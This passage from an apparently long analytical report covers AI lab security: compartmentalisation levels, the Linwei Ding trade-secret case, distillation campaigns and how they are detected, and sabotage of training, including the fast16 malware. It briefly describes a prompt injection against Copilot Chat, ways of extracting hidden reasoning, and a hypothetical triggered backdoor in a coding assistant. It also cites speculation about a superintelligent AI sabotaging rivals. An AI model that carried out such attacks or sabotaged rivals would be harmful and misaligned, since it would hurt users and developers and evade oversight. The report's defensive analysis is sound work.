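| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing, access by role, security training, exit procedures for leavers | Other teams no longer see sensitive work by default |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, software that blocks leaks, monitoring for unusual behaviour, screening of new staff | No personal devices or removable drives, and limits on copying and screen capture |
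| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, isolated networks, two-person access, shielded rooms | Travel approval, disclosure of risky relationships, compulsory holidays, review of publications, searches on leaving |
| ISL5 | Separate sites, staff and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments, and government clearance or an equivalent | No remote work on insights, tighter travel limits, possibly living on site |

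The main idea is to divide the secrets so that no single person or computer has all of them (compartmentalisation). RAND considers ISL1 and ISL2 ordinary good practice and compares ISL3 to what defence contractors already do. At ISL4 and above, working at the laboratory becomes very different, and some measures might need government help.

ISL3, like SL3 for weights, is not designed to stop a state. ISL4 is meant to limit an employee planted by a foreign intelligence service to one compartment, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that such a person is still hard to detect.

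### One training recipe at every level

To show how the levels differ, the paper follows a single request at an invented company. The company's training team has a recipe, a combination of techniques and settings that needs far less computing than competitors' methods. Dr Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

Without compartments or particular safeguards, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who tricks any one of them gets the whole recipe, and nobody knows afterwards how many copies exist. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs the exchange, but every employee can still open the training team's files, so an attacker needs only one stolen login to read them.

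At ISL2, Chen has to go through her manager. The training team's leader sends her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but withholds the recipe, so an attacker who takes over her account finds only the summary. This protection depends entirely on the leader's judgement.

Under ISL3, the recipe is kept in a codeword compartment. Someone cleared for that compartment writes the summary, and sending it to another compartment triggers an alert from monitoring software because the two have never exchanged anything before. An insider who tried to collect summaries from across the company would leave a record of it.

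At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her as the source if it leaked, and her computer applies the copy's export restrictions to anything she writes based on it. Even an intruder with full control of her team's servers can't read the recipe, because it is encrypted with different keys.

At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, so her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it to her compartment on a drive. A foreign intelligence service would have to recruit someone in each compartment.

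The example probably makes the upper levels look easier to work under than they are, because Chen's question has a short answer that reveals little. Researchers often can't say in advance which detail matters. If the summary puzzles her at ISL5, she has to repeat the whole procedure. The summary would still be useful to a thief, since it shows which data make training efficient.

### The Linwei Ding case

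The fullest public account of an insider taking AI secrets comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Arnold cited his indictment as evidence of Chinese espionage.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded it to his own computer. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would mainly help someone build a computing cluster, and the department does not mention any method for training a particular model.

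Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* names the companies as Rongshu and Zhisuan, and quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office.

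The alleged link to the Chinese state was weaker. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai, which aimed to attract skilled people to China. He wrote that he wanted to help raise the country's computing infrastructure to the international level. The US Department of Justice also said the evidence showed he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. His lawyers replied that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

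In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets, finding him guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft will do so. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all the espionage counts for lack of evidence of either but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

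The timing probably hurt the prosecution. Chhabria asked what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files, but Ding applied to the talent plan months after he had stopped. It was also not enough that a Chinese company stood to gain, because a private company in China is not the Chinese government.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Sources disagree on the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, but the State Department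 still imposed sanctions on his business network in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

By comparison, Anthony Levandowski received 18 months in prison for taking self-driving secrets from Google as he left for Uber, a US company (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took missile-detection technology from a California company, received 46 months after pleading guilty to one count, according to the US Department of Justice. The three cases differ too much to infer a sentencing policy, but a link to China did not by itself bring Ding a long sentence.

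Ding copied files in bulk to a personal account without needing malware or an accomplice among the engineers. Google detected and reported the copying, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but the uploads had gone on for about a year. The leak-blocking software and behaviour monitoring at RAND's ISL3 are meant to catch this kind of copying. ISL4 adds a comparison of building-entry logs with travel records, which a borrowed badge could defeat unless the doors also checked fingerprints or faces.

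### Break-ins and suppliers

There is much less public evidence about outsiders who break in. In September 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, warned that they were increasingly targeting proprietary AI models and source code. In CNN's account, the group listed espionage, extortion and the theft of computing resources as motives, but identified no developer that had lost research to a state. Google is well placed to see such attacks, but it also sells security services and is itself a target.

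Security vendors' counts of intrusions do not measure how much AI research is stolen. A vendor's "technology" sector includes many companies that have never trained a frontier model, and the intruder may have wanted customer records or a ransom. Vendors also count intrusions whether or not the intruder took any data. The share of intrusions that hit technology companies could therefore rise even if no AI secrets were stolen, or while many thefts went unnoticed.

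An intruder may find it easier to attack a supplier than the developer. A company that hires people to write example answers for a model, or to rate its replies, learns which skills the developer is working on and how it judges success. Software suppliers may have access to the code. In 2025 researchers showed that GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, could be made to leak source code and passwords from private projects through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the assistant reads. This was a demonstration, with no state involved.

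A breach at a supplier is also poor evidence of who was behind it. RAND's experts thought every class of attacker, including amateurs, could feasibly attack through outside software, so even a serious breach doesn't point to a state without further evidence. Tampering with hardware on its way to the laboratory is much harder, so it would more strongly suggest a state was involved.

Developers can reduce the risk by checking the outside code they use, keeping it at fixed versions and testing new code on separate machines, all of which RAND expects by ISL3. ISL4 forbids cloud-based coding assistants for sensitive work. That is a large sacrifice for companies whose engineers now write much of their code with AI, although a frontier model developer could run its own assistant internally. It would also need to limit which code the assistant can read for each team, because an assistant with access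 to the entire codebase may reveal one team's methods to another.

### What protection costs

Compartments slow research because new ideas often come from combining work in different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that ISL5's ban on working in more than one top compartment would be particularly hard on AI researchers for this reason. Their experts largely accepted that the strictest measures are expensive and would help against states, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly thought shielded rooms and soundproofing were essential, while some from conventional cyber-security doubted they were necessary or worth the money.

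ISL5 also makes hiring harder, because it limits access to people cleared by a single country and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. This rule would have excluded Ding, but also every other foreign researcher in the laboratory, and most of them have presumably stolen nothing. It might not have excluded Gong, who is a citizen of both the US and China. Clearance also does not prove loyalty, since Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, two of RAND's examples of recruited insiders, held US clearances while they spied.

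Even rules that never mention nationality can affect some groups more than others. ISL4 requires approval for travel to high-risk countries and disclosure of relationships that could expose someone to coercion. A researcher with parents in Shanghai would be subject to both rules every time she visited them, while a colleague from Ohio might never be affected by either.

The US has already tried a campaign organised around one country. The Justice Department's China Initiative, begun under the first Trump administration, included a series of prosecutions of US academics of Chinese origin, which rights groups criticised and The Wire China describes as mostly failed. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022 but said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways. The department then wanted to concentrate on brazen thefts of critical technology. Ding, charged in 2024, was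 accused of such a theft, but even then prosecutors could not sustain the espionage counts.

Defenders of a focus on China often cite FBI caseload figures, like the one Arnold quotes, to show the scale of the problem. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said in 2020 that nearly half of the bureau's active counterintelligence cases were tied to China. California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures* reports his remark and notes that Chinese talent programmes came up in both Gong's case and Ding's. This is a reason to ask staff about undisclosed ties to such programmes. Wray's figure is weaker evidence, because an open case doesn't prove a theft and the share depends partly on where the bureau chooses to look.

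RAND notes that extortion can include threats against a target's family, and a state can most easily threaten relatives who live under its control. This makes employees with such relatives more vulnerable to coercion without making them less loyal, and it is a reason for developers to give them a safe way to report an approach.

Suspecting a whole group is also an inefficient way to find spies. Suppose a laboratory employs 600 people of Chinese origin and Chinese intelligence has recruited two of them. Investigating all 600 means treating 598 innocent people as suspects, and it would still miss anyone recruited from the rest of the staff. It could also discourage the 598 from reporting an approach, which may be the laboratory's best chance of finding the two recruits. Monitoring everyone who can open the most sensitive files covers fewer people and would apply regardless of origin, to someone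 like Levandowski as much as to someone like Ding.

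## Detecting the copying of a model through its own outputs

Even a developer that keeps its weights and research secrets safe has to send answers to its customers, and a rival can train its own model on those answers. In this process, called distillation, the rival's model is the student and the copied model is the teacher. The student gets better at the kinds of task the rival's prompts covered, but it does not acquire the teacher's weights or everything the teacher can do.

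The rival can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts or write practice problems for it. The most valuable output is probably the reasoning that many current models write before they answer, because it includes false starts and corrections that the final answer omits. US developers usually hide this reasoning and show customers a summary at most.

### When distillation is illicit

Distillation is ordinary practice in the industry. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Researchers also learn from other companies' models, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that some prominent early work on reasoning built on Google's Gemini. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended distillation as part of how open-source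 AI works, though Meta has an interest in defending it because it publishes models itself.

US developers object to how some companies get their models' outputs and what they do with them. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and its terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. A copying campaign is illicit if the people running it open accounts under false identities, evade a regional ban or break the terms of use. An otherwise honest customer who only breaks the terms is in breach of contract, while running a network of thousands of fake accounts is systematic deception. A campaign is a sub-threshold operation only if the company acts for a state or with its tolerance.

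Critics reply that the accusers also took other people's work. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training (Fortune, 2026). This criticism weakens Anthropic's moral case but has no bearing on whether the fake accounts existed.

### What the developers disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account.

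| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Data attached to requests, which led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, image understanding, and use of software tools and computers | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
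| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1 percent. The overall average per account is also misleading, because Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts and so must have averaged thousands of exchanges on each.

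Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training material even if the original reasoning is hidden.

All three companies reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions and that other companies had corroborated some of them, but it did not publish the underlying data. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

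OpenAI made similar claims that month in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from US models automatically, and got around OpenAI's access restrictions through third-party services that disguised where the requests came from. Google described an attack on Gemini that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. The three US companies compete with one another, which makes their agreement somewhat more persuasive, but all would gain from restrictions on Chinese rivals.

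Uren (2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" against its models, which it said took place between 22 April and 5 June. On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It had counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and found related activity across more than 15,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributed only a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot and was unsure whether a single actor was behind the rest. OpenAI did not reveal how many of the attempts succeeded.

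### Testing the September 2026 advisory

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named in February. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

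Some of the details can't be right. The agencies say DeepSeek copied twelve US models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September, too late to count as mid-2025 even if August does.

The problem is worse for R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Most of the twelve models did not exist then, so the R1 that alarmed Washington cannot have been trained on their outputs. The list also omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 appeared to match. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 later in 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. In that case the copying may well have happened, but the dates are still wrong and the list doesn't explain the original R1's success.

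Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. Moonshot could have run that model on its own machines without creating a false account or evading a regional ban, so using its outputs is not evidence of an illicit campaign. The agencies also complain that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to develop its own software, which may have broken Anthropic's rules but is not distillation.

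The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Their point makes more sense if that cost is what US developers spent to build the models that produced the data, rather than what DeepSeek paid for it. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude returned 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, the replies would have cost DeepSeek only about $4,500.

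These errors suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully against release dates, so the advisory is a poor source for which model was trained on which. The errors do not undermine the companies' evidence of fake accounts, or the agencies' description of how resellers operate. But if the agencies worked mainly from the companies' reports, the advisory adds little independent confirmation. The agencies also infer that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because the number of requests a company sends doesn't show how much its finished model depends on the replies.

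### How much copying explains Chinese progress

Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend in significant part on capabilities taken from US models. It has consistently supported US limits on chip exports to China, and this claim answers the objection that Chinese developers seem to be progressing despite those limits. The denials are as self-interested as the accusations. China's embassy called the White House's version of the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

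The companies' behaviour is fairly good evidence that the copying was useful. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which it would not have done if the outputs were worthless. In October 2026 The Information, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to train their latest releases. *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, in The Indian Express, relayed the report. None of the three companies had immediately responded to it.

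The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the copying helped. At 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in a frontier model's basic training. But a small set of well-chosen examples late in training can change how a model reasons or uses tools far more than the same amount of ordinary web text. The copying model must already be capable enough to benefit, so distillation can't replace the chips and engineers that basic training requires. Anthropic says that distillation at this scale also takes advanced chips.

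Independent researchers from a group that included the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute tested openly published models for traces of copying. They gave each model 90 questions, along with the first few words of a US model's hidden reasoning. Kimi K3 often continued much as Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did. A DeepSeek model and one from the US company Thinking Machines did not resemble Claude. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* quotes the researchers as cautioning that the work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi could, for example, have picked up the style from Claude's outputs on the public web. The DeepSeek result does not rule out copying either, because a model that learned from grades given by Claude would not necessarily reason like Claude.

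The best test would be to train the same student model with and without the copied data, but only the accused companies have that data. OpenAI ran a related experiment, training two copies of one student on a teacher model's programming and defensive cyber-security work. One copy's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other's included only what a customer would see, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first stage of training, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only when both students could use the most computing tested, and the other student did better when both had less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Both students learned from the teacher, so the experiment can't show how much distillation adds overall, but it does suggest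 that visible outputs alone would help a copier a lot.

Nobody outside the accused companies can yet reliably measure how much they benefit from distillation. Even Just Security's article, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. It also reports that Chinese models have trailed US ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and that the US has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing against China's 14 percent. Distillation may be one reason the gap between the models is so small despite the difference in computing. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats it as one of several responses to China's shortage of computing, alongside smuggled chips and remote use of foreign hardware. That seems more plausible than the agencies' claim that it is the core. Axios' *U.S. accuses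 China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time.

### The signals of a campaign

No single request reveals that someone is copying a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of honest customers might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

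Usage patterns can suggest that a customer is copying a model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the agencies' indicators, which include continuous activity around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and unusual ratios of subscriptions to usage. Because subscriptions have a flat price, a copier buys them in bulk and uses each one up, while most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused. These signals have become less reliable because honest programmers now leave AI agents running overnight.

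Copiers can also avoid attention by spreading their requests across many accounts. The July requests that OpenAI counted averaged only four per user over two days. In September, Anthropic described Moonshot passing on almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which looks like light use.

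Developers therefore need to find what connects the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Such links are strong evidence only in combination, since a university class working on one assignment might also send near-identical prompts in the same hour from the same network.

Identity checks make each fake account more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that copiers exploited most. But a reseller can replace banned accounts within hours. Some of its customers may be programmers in China who only want to use Claude, so using a reseller is good evidence that someone is evading a regional ban, but not that they are training a model.

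Some campaigns can be detected only if several companies compare evidence, because the copiers split their traffic among developers, cloud services and resellers. The agencies want these companies to share internet addresses, query volumes and timing patterns. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they already share indicators with other AI companies. The drawback of sharing is that a customer whom one developer wrongly flags may lose access to the others as well.

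### The false-alarm problem

Copiers are a tiny minority of customers, so even an accurate detector can mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a developer has 20 million accounts and 24,000 of them belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90 percent of the copiers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will catch 21,600 offenders, but it will also flag 199,760 innocent accounts. It is right about one flag in ten. The general formula is

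$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{d \times K}{d \times K + f \times (N - K)}$$

where $N$ is the number of accounts, $K$ the number that belong to copiers, $d$ the share of copiers the detector catches, and $f$ the share of innocent accounts it flags.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that its current system has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to accounts, it makes a large difference, though a smaller one when there are fewer offenders to find. The last row below uses the number of accounts in the Moonshot network that Anthropic described in September.

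| Copiers' accounts | Innocent accounts flagged | Copiers caught | Innocent accounts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 1% | 21,600 | 199,760 | 10% |
| 24,000 | 0.1% | 21,600 | 19,976 | 52% |
| 5,380 | 0.1% | 4,842 | 19,995 | 19% |

Anthropic may instead mean 0.1 percent of requests. In that case, a programmer who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month would be wrongly flagged about once a month, so the developer would need to see several flags before acting.

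A second test makes it much more likely that a flagged account belongs to a copier, provided it relies on different evidence. If the second test also catches 90 percent of copiers and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent accounts, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, about nine in ten accounts that fail both will belong to copiers. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because a researcher who runs automated experiments all night could easily fail two usage tests. Combining a usage test with payment records or evidence of a reseller's network would work better.

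The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer does next. An identity check only inconveniences an honest customer, but a ban could stop a small company's product from working. Anthropic now also limits usage and bills persistent abusers for the queries it blocks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Billing an account because of one flag would be hard to justify if half the flags were wrong.

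### Protecting hidden reasoning

Developers have recently put much of their effort into protecting hidden reasoning, which they can do while still answering customers. Some send the reasoning to the customer's computer encrypted, and the customer's software returns it with the next request, so the developer does not have to store it. In summer 2026, the researchers who studied Kimi K3 also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reveal such reasoning without anyone breaking the encryption. The companies then changed their systems.

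OpenAI's repair was incomplete. In October the security firm Xint reported that it could still recover one OpenAI model's reasoning by moving it to another model in a different form. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint a $6,000 reward, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Xint argued that the flaw could have allowed copying at scale, but it did not report training a model on what it recovered. Developers therefore have to check every feature that handles hidden reasoning, including those that only store or shorten a conversation.

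OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their protection of hidden reasoning has improved greatly. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports that the success rate of automated attacks on reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54 percent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, 16,000 attempts would yield about 8,640 pieces of reasoning from the older model and 32 from the newer one. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they cover only the attacks its attacking models tried.

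Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The range is wide, since a 99 percent cut leaves a tenth as much data as a 90 percent cut, and Anthropic describes the evidence as early. The figure refers to reasoning, so distillers may still be collecting ordinary answers. Anthropic also can't count harvesting it fails to detect, so if a distiller had found a new way in, the cut would look larger than it is.

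### Secretly altered answers

The agencies also recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. A developer could shorten the reasoning, use inconsistent methods to reach the correct answer, vary the style or switch the account to a weaker model without saying so. It could also add controlled random noise to its outputs, which makes them harder to learn from but also less accurate for everyone who receives them. If these changes work, the copier pays for data that does little to improve its own model, and may not find out until after training.

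False alarms do much more harm when the developer secretly gives suspected accounts worse answers than when it bans them. A customer banned by mistake will complain, and the developer can correct the error, but one who secretly gets worse answers may never find out, so the developer doesn't learn that its detector was wrong. With the 1 percent detector, nearly 200,000 innocent accounts would be in that position. Safety researchers are especially at risk because they send many similar prompts automatically, and the agencies say that developers should tell these researchers when a model's behaviour changes.

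Copiers may still notice that replies have been secretly altered. According to the agencies, copiers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, and they can send the same prompt from several accounts and compare the replies. Secret alteration therefore probably works best against careless copiers, and for a limited time.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that users can see when it blocks a distillation attempt. A separate safeguard secretly makes Claude Fable 5 less effective for people Anthropic suspects of using the model to develop competing ones. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Willison (2026), who quoted the announcement, believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

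Most of the changes the agencies suggest would leave the content correct but make it less useful for training. A developer that inserted false answers would go further by deliberately corrupting a rival's training data. The rival could reasonably call that data poisoning, even though it had taken the data without permission.

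## Guarding training and computing facilities against sabotage

A state could sabotage an AI developer's training by tampering with its data, code or machines. This would be a larger-scale version of what a developer does when it gives a suspected copier false answers to spoil a rival's training. Many of the controls that protect model weights limit what leaves the network, so they only partly protect against a saboteur, who needs to get something in, and that can be as small as a changed line of code.

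### Three aims and the faults they resemble

| Aim | How it would show | The ordinary fault it resembles | What would point to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade a model's abilities | Lower scores than small trial runs predicted, or more computing for the same score | A bug, poor data or badly chosen settings | The problem disappears on separate machines with a trusted copy of the code |
| Plant hidden behaviour | Normal results until a particular cue appears | An occasional mistake, such as insecure code | Mistakes cluster around one phrase, customer or country |
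| Halt work | Training stops, or customers lose service | A failed chip, a cooling fault, a power cut or a surge in demand | Unrelated parts fail together, or logs contain commands that no employee gave |

Developers test their models constantly, so they would probably notice if sabotage made a model less capable. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI models, expect benchmarks and performance monitoring to catch this fairly easily. But developers may not know why a score is disappointing, because nobody knows exactly how good a new model should be. Sabotage of small experiments would be even harder to detect. If a promising method appeared to fail, the team would probably drop it, leaving no weak model to investigate.

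A backdoor is hidden behaviour triggered by a cue. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that writes exploitable code only when it detects an American software project, and rarely enough to stay within the normal error rate. An engineer who found one of these flaws would fix it without investigating further.

Operators notice at once when a training run halts, but they may not know why. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, roughly one every three hours. It attributed six of them to silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. At that rate of interruption, one more failed component would not look suspicious.

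### fast16, a precedent from 2005

The closest precedent for sabotage that looks like bad engineering comes from nuclear weapons research. *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet*, published by the US security company SentinelOne in April 2026, describes malware called fast16 with components from 2005. One part spread between computers on the same network and avoided machines that had common security products. Another part intercepted programs as they loaded from disk. When it recognised certain calculation software, it altered the instructions in memory so that the software produced wrong numbers.

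SentinelOne could not identify all the software that fast16 was built to corrupt. Its best candidates were programs for crash tests, building design and water modelling. In May, *Fast16*, by Symantec, another US security company, confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as crashes and explosions. The tampering began only if the simulation involved high explosives and a material denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density that uranium reaches only under the shock of an implosion bomb.

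The malware then lowered the reported pressure, slightly at first. In one version, it would fall to 1 percent of its true value by the time the density reached 60. If the decline is linear, the reported pressure would be about 3 percent too low at a density of 31 and 10 percent too low at 33.

In *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the journalist Zetter explains how the sabotage could pass for a design problem. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told her that engineers would probably not have found a drop of 1 to 5 percent unusual. They would have concluded that the bomb design was failing and wasted time trying to fix it. Another computer on the same network would have given the same wrong answer, because fast16 had spread there too.

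The attackers also seem to have followed the engineers' work. Their code covered up to ten versions of the simulation software, and they apparently added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers had blamed the software and gone back to an earlier release. If so, somebody was telling the attackers which version was in use.

#### The link to the United States

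The main evidence about who built fast16 comes from tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers took from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and leaked in 2017. One tool listed the file names of software that the agency's hackers might find on a target's computer, with advice on how to react. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the NSA knew what fast16 was and considered it friendly, so either the United States or an ally could have built it.

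SentinelOne also found traces of an old style of Unix programming that it associates with government and military work. This is a much weaker clue, since many civilian engineers learned the same habits. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judges the malware "probably US in origin", while SecurityWeek says only that the United States may have developed it. Zetter allows that it could have come from Israel or another US ally.

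No government appears to have admitted responsibility. The target is also uncertain. Schneier writes that the attackers used fast16 against Iran, and the timing and the focus on uranium support this, but Albright told Zetter that he could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. An analysis in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs* calls Iran "a credible target". Its authors worked with Symantec and Zetter, so these accounts do not independently confirm one another.

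It is also unknown when fast16 infected its targets, whether they ever found it, and whether it delayed a weapon. Symantec isn't sure how the engineers interpreted the false results, which might have made a good design look bad or a bad one look good, or might have just looked odd.

The Chinese security company Antiy accepts the technical finding, but its *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* argues that the timing of SentinelOne's disclosure served American psychological warfare in the Middle East. Antiy rightly disputes the claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet, the US-Israeli malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, but by Zetter's account an agent had installed it in Iran in 2007. Antiy's suggestion that fast16 also threatened bridges and water systems has weaker support. It relies on SentinelOne's early list of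 candidate programs, and Symantec has confirmed only the two explosion simulators, though it says some of the patterns could belong to other programs.

#### Could it work on AI training?

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, speculates in *Import AI 457* that a superintelligent AI might use a tool like fast16 to stop others from building rival systems. A state could have the same motive today.

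The attack would not be easy to repeat against an AI developer. The makers of fast16 had to know the exact versions of widely used commercial programs. A frontier developer's training code is private and may change every day, so the attacker would need lasting access to the company. Training also tolerates some random error, because small mistakes in different directions tend to cancel over trillions of fragments of text. A consistent error would do more harm but would also be easier to find by repeating the calculation elsewhere.

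### How few documents can corrupt a model

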